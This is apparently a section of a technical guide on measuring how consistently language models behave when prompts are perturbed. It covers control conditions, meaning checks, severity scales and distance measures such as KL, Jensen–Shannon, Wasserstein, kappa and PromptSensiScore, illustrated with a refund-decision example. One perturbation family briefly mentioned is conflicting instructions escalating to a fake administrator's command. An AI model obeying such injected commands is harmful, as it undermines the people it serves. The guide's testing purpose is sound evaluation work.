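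A control can also be too gentle. If it disturbs the model less than an ordinary human rewording would, the edit of interest will look unusually disruptive even if it isn't. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrases written by GPT-4o barely lowered the accuracy of open models on multiple-choice tests and occasionally raised it, while typos and spacing changes lowered it by several points. They suggest that a language model may make a question easier by standardising its wording. Their evidence is about accuracy, though, which can stay the same even when a paraphrase changes many answers, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

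Flips in both directions also limit what the comparison with paraphrases can show about bias. The researchers reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of decision scenarios in which only the person's age, race or gender varies. On the 70B model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Yet none of the 14 demographic changes was significant when compared with the matched paraphrases, on either model. Those tests compare how much the answers move, regardless of direction. A paraphrase that pushes half of the scenarios towards "yes" and half towards "no" could move the answers as much as the change of race does, yet have an average effect of zero. The null result therefore leaves open whether race shifts the answers in one direction.

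When the researchers did test for a change in a particular direction, they found an effect. They gave Qwen3-32B short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for the profession. Swapping a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, although swaps flipped the answer only 0.7 points more often than paraphrases did. Likewise, a tester who suspects that loyalty makes the refund system more generous should test for more generosity as well as for any change.

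### Controls for added text

The loyalty remark adds a sentence without changing the existing ones, so a paraphrase is an awkward control for it. A better control adds a sentence unrelated to loyalty, of the same length and in the same place, such as "I am writing this on the train to work." Both additions are 40 characters long, including the space before the sentence.

*FinPersona-Bench* (2026) uses this design for simulated trading agents, each with an assigned investment style. One group received its instructions only at the start, and a second received them again at every step. A third received a standard legal notice at every step, which matched the repeated instructions in length and position but contained no instruction. The notice alone had a small but detectable effect (p = 0.04), and repeating the real instructions changed behaviour about ten times as much. The estimated probability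 that an agent showed its intended style was 66.5% with instructions at the start only, 62.7% with the notice and 87.3% with repeated instructions. A control can make an effect look larger as well as smaller. Here, repetition gained 21 percentage points over no added text and 25 over the notice.

The train sentence still differs from the loyalty remark in more than loyalty, because it makes no friendly gesture. If the tester wants to know whether the system rewards loyalty or just warmth, a second control could say "I really love the style of your boots." Each control supports a narrower claim than the one before:

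| Comparison for the loyalty runs | What remains as a possible cause |
|---|---|
| More clean runs | Any change to the message |
| An irrelevant sentence of equal length | Anything the remark conveys, including its tone |
| A warm sentence without loyalty | Loyalty, or the words used to express it |
| Ten different mentions of loyalty against ten warm sentences | Mostly loyalty itself |

*The Quine Test* (2026), which runs models on written descriptions of a model's behaviour, uses four controls: reruns with fresh seeds, 529 words about ocean currents, no system prompt, and unrelated prose at matched lengths. The researchers registered only the reruns and the ocean text in advance. Registration matters because a tester who can choose among four controls after seeing the results can usually find one that the effect exceeds.

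When a language model writes the perturbed version, it may also make changes nobody asked for. *RATE* (2024) shows this by rewriting a text twice, for example from positive to negative and back to positive. If only the sentiment changed, the double rewrites should score the same as the originals, but they do not. The refund tester could ask a model to add the loyalty remark and then remove it. The result is a useful control because it contains the model's incidental edits without the loyalty remark.

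### Checking that meaning survives

A control must preserve the meaning of the original, and so must any perturbation that should leave behaviour unchanged. Romanou and colleagues count an edit as preserving meaning if it neither changes the correct answer to the task nor removes information needed to reach it. A language model judged 100 examples for each pairing of benchmark and perturbation. For the riskiest edits (typos, deleted common words, merged and split words), three experts also labelled 35 examples per pairing. Of all the cases judged, 99.8% kept the crucial information.

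*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses a stricter test. Five annotators read about 1,250 pairs of questions that an automatic check had accepted as equivalent and decided whether both asked exactly the same thing. They agreed with the check on 98.0% of pairs from a general-knowledge set but only 92.4% from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If the other 7.6% of GSM8K pairs did ask different things, a perfectly consistent system could change its answer on all of them, which is more than the 6.0% flip rate of the 70B DeepSeek model on paraphrased medical questions. Keeping only the pairs that every automatic judge accepted raised agreement to about 97.7%.

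Many testers use embeddings to check whether a perturbation preserves meaning. Embeddings turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts used in similar ways get similar lists, but words with similar embeddings aren't always interchangeable. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, replaces medical terms with the candidate synonym whose embedding is most similar, and gives the example of "auscultation" becoming "stethoscope". Auscultation is the act of listening to the body and a stethoscope is the instrument, so a model could reasonably change its answer after this replacement.

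Language models make better judges, but they can be too lenient. *SPARTA* (2025), which paraphrases instructions for finding objects in images, reports that a model accepted rewrites so long or abstract that they read like riddles. The researchers then kept only rewrites that got the judge's top score and stayed close to the original meaning. For *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a model rated 50 edited texts of each of four kinds on a scale of 1 to 5, and none scored 2 or lower. The researchers still warn that changing one word in a short tool description can shift its meaning, as when "standard deviation" becomes "variance measure". A variance is the square of a standard deviation, so a system that took the new wording literally could pass the tool the wrong number. Short technical texts are therefore worth reading by hand.

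Whether a paraphrase is fair also depends on the task's rules. "I bought these a month ago" is a fair paraphrase of "I bought these 33 days ago" in conversation, but not under a policy with a 30-day limit.

### Grading severity

Testing a perturbation at several strengths shows how behaviour worsens as the disturbance grows. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, applied seven families of perturbation, each at five levels, to 100 school mathematics problems. Six families should leave the correct answer unchanged: paraphrase, typing errors, formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding with inessential material, and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, and the system should say so.

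A model generated 5,673 candidates, and 4,473 of them (78.9%) passed automatic checks of their numbers, their meaning or, for the seventh family, whether they really had no answer. Golsefid then labelled each test by its measured severity, not the severity requested, so a paraphrase requested at level 3 but measured at level 2 counts as level 2. Otherwise a model might seem to withstand heavy paraphrasing only because the paraphrases were milder than requested.

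For the first five families the measure is the share of characters that changed:

severity = 1 − 2M/T

Here M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of both texts. Each family has its own severity ranges for the five levels. Conflicting instructions are ranked by explicitness, from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's command.

Golsefid's Collapse Point is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own clean accuracy. GPT-4o-mini solved 89.3% of the clean problems, so it collapses at the first level where it solves fewer than 71.4%.

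| Family | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Typing errors | none | none | none | 2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | 1 | none |
| Padding | none | none | 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable problems | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The table shows weaknesses that an average would hide, but the numbers need careful reading. The threshold is relative, so o4-mini would count as collapsed at 78% accuracy, even though Phi-4-mini solves only 72% of the clean problems. The paraphrase family has 573 tests, or about 115 per level if they are spread evenly. At that size, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so a model close to its threshold can cross it by chance at any of the five levels.

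The five levels in the last row are kinds of unanswerable problem rather than increasing strengths of disturbance, as Golsefid acknowledges: missing information, fabricated evidence, a value nobody can know yet, a fabricated entity and an impossible premise. All four models did badly on impossible premises, which come fifth. If that kind had come first, every model's Collapse Point would be 1. The row also distorts the combined curve, in which o4-mini falls from 98% on clean problems to 65% at level 5. Much of that drop comes from the impossible premises, but the curve makes it look like an effect of stronger disturbance.

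*Perturbation Dose Responses* estimates the dose, in tokens, at which half of the runs switch to a different outcome, instead of using a fixed threshold. The researchers claim a definite switching point only if the whole uncertainty interval lies within the range of doses they tested.

Counting characters measures how much the text changed, which can differ greatly from how much the answer should change. In the refund example:

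| Change to the customer's message | Severity by characters | Should the decision change? |
|---|---|---|
| "33 days" becomes "23 days" | 0.02 | Yes, to a full refund |
| Loyalty sentence added | 0.27 | No |
| Train sentence added | 0.27 | No |

Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, grade how much reason an edit gives to change the answer, from 0 (no reason) to 3 (the edit clearly shifts support to another available answer). One annotator graded 192 edits, half to questions and half to a model's written reasoning steps, and a second annotator regraded some of them with substantial agreement. Grades from a language model with the same instructions correlated with the annotator's at about 0.89, while embedding distance had a slightly negative correlation with the annotator's grades. For example, swapping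 "meat" for "vegetable" in a description of bacon changes the meaning a lot but may have no bearing on the question.

On this scale, more than half of the edits in a published set of damaged reasoning steps had a strength of 0 or 1. The earlier researchers had expected such edits to change the models' answers, so some of the apparent stubbornness was probably a sensible response to weak edits.

Le and colleagues then calculate a separate flip rate for each strength:

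FR(s) = changed answers among edits of strength s ÷ all edits of strength s

A system should have a low FR(0) and a high FR(3). When Le and colleagues edited the questions, FR(0) often exceeded 20% for the four small open models they tested. When they edited the reasoning steps instead, FR(0) was close to zero. Llama 3 8B changed 84% of its answers on a set of science questions after strong edits to the question, but only 29% after strong edits to its reasoning. Le and colleagues recommend comparing models only within one type of perturbation, because edits of equal strength have different effects depending on where they are made. Their estimates of FR(3) for reasoning steps are also noisier, because they had few strong edits of that kind.

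### Which perturbations count

Testers have no natural list of perturbations to sample from, so the ones they choose determine what "consistent" means in practice. *perturber* (2026), a software service for altering test questions, offers paraphrases with new vocabulary, free paraphrases, changes of reading level, two kinds of typing errors and restatements with double negatives, among others.

Romanou and colleagues show how much the choice of perturbation matters. For each of four groups of harmless edits, they recorded the largest fall in accuracy that any edit in the group caused, in per cent, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Padding here means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and added context means material such as personas or emotional phrases.

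| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |

Across all four groups, GPT-5 is the least steady of the three models. With only typos and padding, GPT-5 averages 5.05 and Llama 7.07, so the two swap places. With padding alone, GPT-5 is the steadiest. Across the experiments, a single perturbation changed the order of the models in 63% of cases. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and each question got one run per condition, so part of the variation is run-to-run noise. Taking the worst edit in each group also penalises models more when a group contains more edits.

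The effect of a perturbation family also depends on the tasks. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) perturbs four sources of information that an agent uses: the user's request, written procedures, context from earlier steps and descriptions of tools. For each source, it removes information, adds irrelevant information or makes information wrong, which gives twelve families. On APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and law, edits to procedures did the most damage. On Toolathlon, which has long tasks in everyday software, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other perturbation.

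Model rankings also changed between benchmarks. Kimi K3 lost only 2.5% of its clean score on APEX-Agents, the smallest loss of the ten models, but 28.1% on Toolathlon. It also had the lowest clean score on APEX-Agents, 40.0 against an average of 70.3. Each benchmark had only 25 tasks, so one task is worth 4 points of the clean score, and small differences in relative loss are unreliable.

When Xu and colleagues removed necessary information, they expected the agent to ask for it, and a simulated user then supplied it. An average over their twelve families therefore mixes tests where the agent should carry on as before with tests where it should change its behavior. Among the changes to tool descriptions, a false description reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a whole tool. A tool with a false description still runs, so the agent gets no error message.

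*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) finds that the ranking of perturbations by damage depends on the measure and is only partly the same across models. A tester therefore cannot assume that the most damaging perturbation families in another study will also be the most damaging in their own.

For the refund system, the better source is the shop's own mail. A tester could sort a few hundred real messages and find, say, that many contain typos, some mention loyalty, a few threaten bad reviews and almost none have odd line breaks. Sampling families in those proportions estimates how consistent the system is for a typical customer. That estimate is poor for customers who learn that a certain phrase gets refunds, because they will use it far more often than past mail suggests. The tester needs a separate set for them, made up of the phrases they would be most tempted to use, with its results reported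 separately.

Meaning checks can unintentionally change the mix of tests. Golsefid's suite ended up with 818 formatting tests but only 389 unanswerable problems. An average over all the tests therefore gives formatting, where no model collapsed, about twice the weight of unanswerable problems, where every model collapsed.

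## Measuring distance between choices, labels and ratings

The refund system can refuse, offer a partial refund or pay in full, so the share of each outcome describes its decisions completely. Many benchmarks also have the model pick an option, a label or a rating from a fixed list. For such closed answers, a distance compares two lists of shares. In the refund example, these are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the clean condition and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 when the customer mentions her loyalty. Testers use about ten measures for this comparison, and they give different results for the size of the change and sometimes for whether there is one.

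### Counting changed answers

The flip rate needs one answer per item in each condition. If the tester takes the most common answer of twenty runs, the refund request does not flip, because refusal is still the most common answer. A test at temperature zero shows no effect for the same reason. If the remark had instead produced 8 refusals, 10 partial refunds and 2 full refunds, the most common answer would change to a partial refund and the request would count as a flip, although this shift would cost the shop less than the shift that actually occurred.

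The tester can compare single runs instead. Agreement then falls from 54% between two clean runs to 37% between a clean run and a loyalty run. This measure detects the change, but it mixes a shift in behaviour with a change in variability. If some other remark made the system refuse every time, its runs would agree with clean runs 70% of the time, more than the 54% between clean runs, even though the remark had changed the system's behaviour.

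Two loyalty runs agree only 34% of the time, so some of the disagreement between the conditions arises because the loyalty condition is more variable. Disagreement between the conditions is 0.63, and the average disagreement within them is (0.46 + 0.66)/2 = 0.56. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.07. The result would be zero only if the two lists of shares were identical. Tests for a shift often use the energy distance, which follows the same logic.

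*Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of physics problems, computes a flip rate over all six pairs among four versions of each problem, but uses it only as a secondary check. The flip rate depends on the software that extracts the answer from the reply and on how the model chooses its tokens, and it does not capture changes in confidence that leave the top answer the same. It also excludes pairs with an unreadable answer, so a model that often breaks the required format is judged on fewer pairs.

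### Comparing whole distributions

The distance that served for the noise floor is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ × the sum of |p − q| over all responses

Here p is a response's share in the clean condition and q its share in the perturbed one. The total variation distance between the clean and loyalty conditions is 0.30, so at least 30% of the runs, or six of the twenty, would have to change category to turn one row of counts into the other. Total variation is easy to explain, but it treats all changes of category alike and gives little weight to rare responses. If a system that never paid out ten times the price started doing so in 2% of runs, the distance would be only 0.02.

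Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios instead of differences:

KL(p‖q) = the sum of p × log(p/q) over all responses

With base-2 logarithms, KL is measured in bits. It is 0.29 bits from clean to loyalty but 0.33 bits from loyalty to clean, so a tester has to state the direction. KL also has no upper limit. It is infinite if a response occurs in the first condition but never in the second, because the ratio then divides by zero.

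This happens often with small samples. A response with a true probability of 0.1 is missing from 12% of sets of twenty runs. If the clean runs had come out as 14 refusals, 6 partial refunds and no full refund, KL from loyalty to clean would be infinite. The usual fix is to add a small number to every count, but adding 0.5 gives 0.81 bits and adding 0.01 gives 2.45 bits, so the result depends largely on the number chosen.

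Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each list with their average, m:

JSD = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

For the refund example, m is 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, and the JSD is 0.075 bits. The JSD is the same in both directions and cannot exceed 1 bit. With natural logarithms, the value becomes 0.052 and the maximum becomes ln 2, about 0.69. Some researchers report the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.27 with base-2 logarithms and 0.23 with natural logarithms. The same comparison can therefore be reported as four different numbers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports the divergence in some tables and the distance in others, and warns readers not to compare the two directly.

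JSD values are also hard to judge by eye because, for small changes, they grow roughly with the square of the shift. The paraphrase moves the refund system by 0.10 in total variation, a third of the loyalty shift, but its JSD is 0.008 bits, about a ninth of the loyalty shift's. Like total variation, JSD is above zero even between two sets of clean runs. With twenty runs per set and three possible responses, it averages about 0.036 bits by chance alone, so the paraphrase is well below the noise floor on this measure too.

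If the tester can read the model's probabilities, they don't need to sample. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model with an edited version of itself by merging the 100 likeliest next tokens of each and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. On one group of prompts, the JSD was 0.294, the total variation was 0.568, and the top token differed in 56.6% of cases. On another group, the figures were 0.246, 0.502 and 49.3%. All three measures were higher for the first group, but a JSD of 0.29 in one study and a total variation of 0.57 in another may describe the same change.

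### When the answers have an order

A change from refusal to a full refund is larger than a change from refusal to a partial refund, but none of the distances so far reflects this. The 1-Wasserstein distance does. It is the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other, where moving a run by one step on the scale costs 1. For ordered answers one step apart, the tester adds up the differences between the running totals:

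W = |0.7 − 0.4| + |0.9 − 0.7| = 0.5

In the clean condition, 70% of runs refuse and 90% either refuse or offer only a partial refund. With the loyalty remark, these shares fall to 40% and 70%, so the distance is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. For the imagined counts of 8, 10 and 2, the distance is 0.3 + 0 = 0.3, although the total variation is the same. The order is reversed under JSD, which is 0.078 bits for the milder, imagined shift and 0.075 for the real one.

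| Clean (14, 4, 2) compared with | Paraphrase (12, 5, 3) | Loyalty (8, 6, 6) | Milder shift (8, 10, 2) | Always refuses (20, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer flips | No | No | Yes | No |
| Agreement between single runs (0.54 between clean runs) | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| KL from clean, bits | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 | infinite |
| JSD, bits | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.169 |
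| Wasserstein, steps | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Change in average generosity, steps | +0.15 | +0.50 | +0.30 | −0.40 |

The Wasserstein distance depends on the spacing of the scale. Counting steps puts a partial refund halfway between no refund and a full one. If the shop's partial refund is only 10% of the price, the loyalty shift comes to 0.21 of the price and the milder shift to 0.03, a ratio of seven instead of less than two. The tester can look up the spacing for money, but equal spacing on a rating scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly" is only a convention.

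Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, chose this distance for personality questionnaires because JSD does not measure how far an answer moves along a five-point scale. They gave 13 open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, a written persona and a questionnaire item in 625 equivalent versions. The versions combined five wordings each of the persona, the instruction and the item with five sets of option symbols, such as 1–5 or A–E. Across models and questionnaires, the average distance between the answers to two versions ranged from 0.50 to 1.06 points, on a scale whose ends are four points apart.

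Small distances weren't always a good sign. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models, hardly reacted when some parts of the prompt changed, and Schwager and colleagues read this as a failure to process those parts. They therefore also measured how far the answers moved when the persona changed, which should affect them. For some items, the harmless changes explained more of the variation than the persona did, even among the largest models. This may be partly because the personas say little about the traits in question. The result is also based on the probabilities of the option symbols, which can differ from the answers the same model writes out.

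### Correcting for agreement by chance

Two systems that refuse 95% of requests will agree on most of them even if neither reads the customer's message. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, which is calculated from how often each answer occurs overall. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two sets of answers, and *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) uses it to measure agreement between repeated runs of a language model.

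The phi coefficient and mutual information also work on paired answers. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It is 1 when the answers always match, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when the perturbation tends to reverse them. Mutual information measures how much knowing the clean answer reduces uncertainty about the perturbed one. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), the study of altered patient descriptions, treats higher mutual information as a sign of more stable decisions.

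None of these can say anything about the single refund request. Its clean and loyalty runs are independent draws, so the observed agreement of 0.37 is exactly what the shares predict. Kappa, phi and mutual information would all be zero in expectation, whether the remark had a large effect or none. They need many different items, each with an answer in both conditions. Suppose four systems each decide 100 refund requests, once without and once with the loyalty remark:

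| System | Refuses both times | Pays both times | Refuses, then pays | Pays, then refuses | Flip rate | Kappa | Phi | Mutual information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| C | 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.004 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 45 | 45 | 0.90 | −0.80 | −0.80 | 0.53 |

System D reverses nine decisions in ten, but has the same mutual information as system A, which keeps nine in ten. Mutual information measures how predictable the second answer is from the first, and a system that always does the opposite is perfectly predictable. System B is the one that loyalty influences, since all ten of its flips go towards paying, yet it scores as slightly more stable on phi and mutual information than A, whose flips go both ways and may be noise.

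System C has the same flip rate as A and B but a kappa below zero. Since 95% of its answers are refusals in each condition, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, slightly more than the 90% observed. This is the kappa paradox, which is common in practice. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although raters agreed in 13 of 14 cases on one and in all 14 on the other.

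Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. With two possible answers, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of one of them. For system C this is 0.095, and AC1 is 0.89. The choice of coefficient can change the conclusion. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), one set of yes-or-no judgements, of which only 11.8% were "yes", has a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) drops Fleiss' kappa because of the paradox and instead reports the plain share of prompt pairs that give the same label, along with a measure of task performance.

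For a perturbation test, the plain share and the four counts together are usually more informative than any chance-corrected coefficient. Chance correction is used to judge whether two raters share a skill. A tester who perturbs a prompt wants to know how many decisions changed, and the noise floor already provides the comparison with chance.

### Which way the answers move

The distances above have no sign, so a tester who suspects that answers shift in a particular direction needs a signed measure. One option is the change in average generosity, shown in the last row of the distance table. Another is the change in log-odds. The log-odds of refusal fall from ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in the clean condition to ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 with the loyalty remark, a drop of 1.25, which divides the odds of refusal by 3.5.

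Over many items, a regression estimates the average shift:

change in score = β × direction + error

The direction is +1 when the edit goes one way (a male biography becomes female) and −1 for the reverse. The coefficient β is then the typical shift per edit, with a sign and a unit. Coding both directions also helps avoid mistaking a general effect of editing for an effect of direction. If edits lowered the score in both directions, the +1 and −1 items would cancel and β would stay near zero.

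Cancellation is also the method's weakness. If loyalty made the system more generous on cheap orders and stricter on expensive ones, β could be zero even though half of the decisions changed.

### Which measures detect a small shift

*Compared to What?*, which compares edits with matched paraphrases, also compares the measures used to do so. The true size of an effect is unknown in its real data, so the researchers simulated effects of known size. They started from the log-odds of "yes" that two Llama models gave for 100 patient descriptions and three questions about care. They added random noise to each value to simulate a paraphrase, and separate random noise plus a further random shift to simulate an edit. For each setting, they ran 1,000 simulations and counted how often each measure detected the further shift.

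JSD and KL detected moderate shifts reliably. In one of the settings shown in detail, their detection rate was near-perfect, while the rates for flip rate, mutual information and phi stayed near 5%, about what false alarms alone would produce. When the extra shift was zero, the average false-alarm rate was 4.3%, so the advantage of JSD and KL did not come from excess false alarms.

The gap was widest for the question about whether a patient needs resources such as laboratory tests. The smaller model answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 original descriptions, and mutual information and phi detected nothing at any size of shift. With 99 identical answers, mutual information could be at most 0.08 bits, so it could hardly fall. Phi is undefined if every answer in one condition is the same.

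The difference arises partly because reducing a probability to a yes or a no loses information. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the probability of "no" triples but the top answer is still "yes". The JSD between the two distributions is about 0.02 bits. The simulation also computes JSD and KL from the exact probabilities, but computes flip rate, mutual information and phi from only one yes or no drawn at random for each description. Part of the gap therefore comes from the data rather than the formula. A tester who can only sample answers can narrow the gap by running each item many times and computing the distance from the observed share of each answer.

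The Bias-in-Bios biographies of professors and nurses show the same loss with real data. Swapping the gender shifted Qwen3-32B's log-odds by about half a unit but barely raised the flip rate. The log-odds vary by 15 to 20 units between biographies, so a half-unit shift seldom changes which profession the model picks. JSD rose by only 0.005, which is statistically clear but hard to interpret. With the smaller Qwen3-8B and 1,724 biographies instead of 4,472, the flip rate result was no longer significant (p = 0.09), but the JSD, KL and regression results still were.

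Whether half a unit matters depends on how the model is used. It multiplies the odds by about 0.6, which would lower a biography's chance of "professor" from 50% to 38% but barely change a chance of 99.9%. If people use only the model's top answer, the flip rate is close to the practical effect, but if a recruiter ranks candidates by the model's score, the half unit could matter throughout the list.

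*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words in the question. In its example cases, 60–80% of the important contributions reversed, doubled or halved after a trivial change to the prompt template, even though the answer stayed the same. These shifts may help explain why a model is fragile, but they occur in its internal calculations, and a customer who gets the same refusal both times has still seen consistent behaviour.

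### PromptSensiScore

In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed PromptSensiScore (PSS), which later studies have adopted. For each question, they write twelve prompts with the same meaning, mark the model's answer to each as right (1) or wrong (0), and average the absolute difference between marks over all 66 pairs of prompts. PSS is the mean of these averages over the dataset, and they generally regard a model with a PSS below 0.1 as highly robust.

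For questions with a known answer, PSS compares only whether the answers are correct. Suppose the right option is D, and a model answers A under four prompts, B under another four and C under another four. Every answer is wrong, so every difference is zero and the model's PSS is 0, the best possible value, even though 73% of the prompt pairs gave different answers. In the refund example, both partial and full refunds are wrong on the strict reading, so switching from partial to full refunds would not raise a system's PSS.

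The threshold of 0.1 is also more lenient than it looks. If a model answers k of the twelve prompts correctly, the question scores

S = k × (12 − k) ÷ 66

If a model gets one of a question's twelve wordings wrong, 11 of the 66 pairs of wordings disagree, and the question scores 11/66 = 0.17. A model could do this on 60% of the questions, answer the rest consistently, and still have a PSS of 0.1. The highest possible score is 0.55, when six answers are right and six are wrong, although *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) describes the score as ranging from 0 to 1.

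PSS also depends heavily on accuracy. For a given average accuracy a, it cannot exceed about 2.18 × a × (1 − a). Any model with an accuracy above roughly 95% or below roughly 5% is therefore scored as robust, however its errors are distributed. This may partly explain why Zhuo and colleagues found that PSS fell almost linearly as model performance rose on the easier datasets.

Liu and Chu also use a finer measure, the difference between two prompts in the log-probability of the correct answer. On a set of science questions, Qwen1.5-4B had an average difference of 2.49 before any intervention, or a factor of about 12 in probability. This measure detects changes in confidence even when correctness doesn't change. It doesn't show which wrong answer the model prefers, and it requires access to probabilities.

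### Requiring every answer to agree

A stricter score counts an item as consistent only if every answer to it is the same. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) call this score the total agreement rate and compute it over repeated runs of unchanged prompts. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) apply it across 24 combinations of two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three kinds of random noise and two temperatures.

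The score compares the answers themselves, so it avoids the main fault of PSS by counting a model that gives three different wrong answers as inconsistent. But it falls as the tester adds configurations, even if the system stays the same. Suppose each configuration gives the right answer with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is 0.96 for two configurations, 0.82 for ten, 0.62 for 24 and 0.13 for a hundred. Scores based on different numbers of configurations are therefore not comparable, whereas the average agreement between pairs of configurations would stay at about 0.96.

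The all-agree rate also scores an item with 23 matching answers and one different answer the same as an item split evenly. On uncertain items, it soon falls to about zero as runs are added. The probability that all twenty clean runs of the refund system agree is 0.0008, and it is even smaller with the loyalty remark, so the score could not distinguish the two conditions.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues address the first problem with a random baseline, the all-agree rate that would result if each configuration succeeded independently at the model's average accuracy. On IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, nine models were right 95–97% of the time. They gave the same answer in all 24 configurations for 81–94% of the reviews, well above the baseline of 33–54%. A model can exceed the baseline without being very stable, however, because the baseline treats all reviews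 as equally difficult. A model that always misjudged the same 4% of reviews and got the rest right would have an all-agree rate of 100%. Exceeding the baseline shows mainly that errors cluster on particular items.

Across the six datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in the score, and the researchers suggest that measuring robustness separately may deserve less emphasis. Their results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, are a reason for caution. There, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger model gave consistent answers to 78% of the questions and the smaller one to 56%. With 100 questions per dataset, a 22-point gap is unlikely to be chance. Each configuration had a single run at a temperature above zero, so some of the measured sensitivity to the prompt is ordinary run-to-run variation.

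### Matching the measure to the data

The choice of distance depends on the type of answer and on whether the tester can read the model's probabilities or only collect its replies. Computing JSD or KL from probabilities requires access that providers of closed models often do not give. It also does not suit a model that reasons at length before answering, because no single next token has probabilities that represent its decision. Shares of each answer across repeated runs work for any system, provided that both conditions have the same number of runs and the tester subtracts or reports the noise floor.

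| Answer and purpose | With access to probabilities | With samples only |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered choices or labels | JSD for each item, with its unit | Total variation between the shares from repeated runs |
| Ratings or other ordered answers | Wasserstein distance between the probabilities, with the spacing stated | Wasserstein distance between the shares |
| A suspected direction | Regression on the log-odds | Change in the average, or in the share of the suspected answer |
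| Many items, one run each | Flip rate as a supplement to JSD | Flip rate in each direction, beside the flip rate between two clean runs |
| Several equivalent prompts | Average JSD over all pairs of prompts | Average agreement over all pairs; the all-agree rate only with the number of prompts |
| A known correct answer | Change in the log-probability of that answer | Accuracy in each condition, beside agreement between the answers themselves |

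## Measuring distance between written responses and action sequences

The refund system sends its customers written replies, so getting the counts of 14, 4 and 2 required somebody to read twenty replies and sort them into categories. When there are too many replies to read, or no fixed list of outcomes to sort them into, testers compute a distance from the text itself, using shared characters or words, embeddings, entailment, or another language model as judge.

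A useful test for all of these methods is a pair of replies that differ by one word but state opposite decisions. For example, the system tells a customer in one run that she is "eligible for a refund" and in another that she is "not eligible for a refund".

### Shared characters and words

The simplest measures compare two strings character by character or word by word. Character edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. The refund pair differs by the word "not" and a space, which makes four edits. The longer string has 25 characters, so the normalised distance is 4/25 = 0.16. Counting whole words instead gives one edit out of five, or 0.20.

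Word F1 is a similarity, so 1 means that both texts contain the same words:

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ total words in both texts

The two texts in the refund pair have nine words in total and share four, which count once in each text, so the overlap is 8/9 = 0.89. ROUGE-L, a measure from research on summaries, counts only shared words that occur in the same order, and also gives 0.89. BLEU, from machine translation, counts shared runs of one to four words and penalises a text that is shorter than its reference. It gives 0.78 with "not eligible for a refund" as the reference and 0.67 the other way round, so testers who use BLEU have to say which text was the reference.

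By all of these measures the two replies are close. The table compares four replies with "not eligible for a refund":

| Reply | Same decision? | Word F1 | Word edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not eligible for any refund" | Yes | 0.80 | 0.20 |
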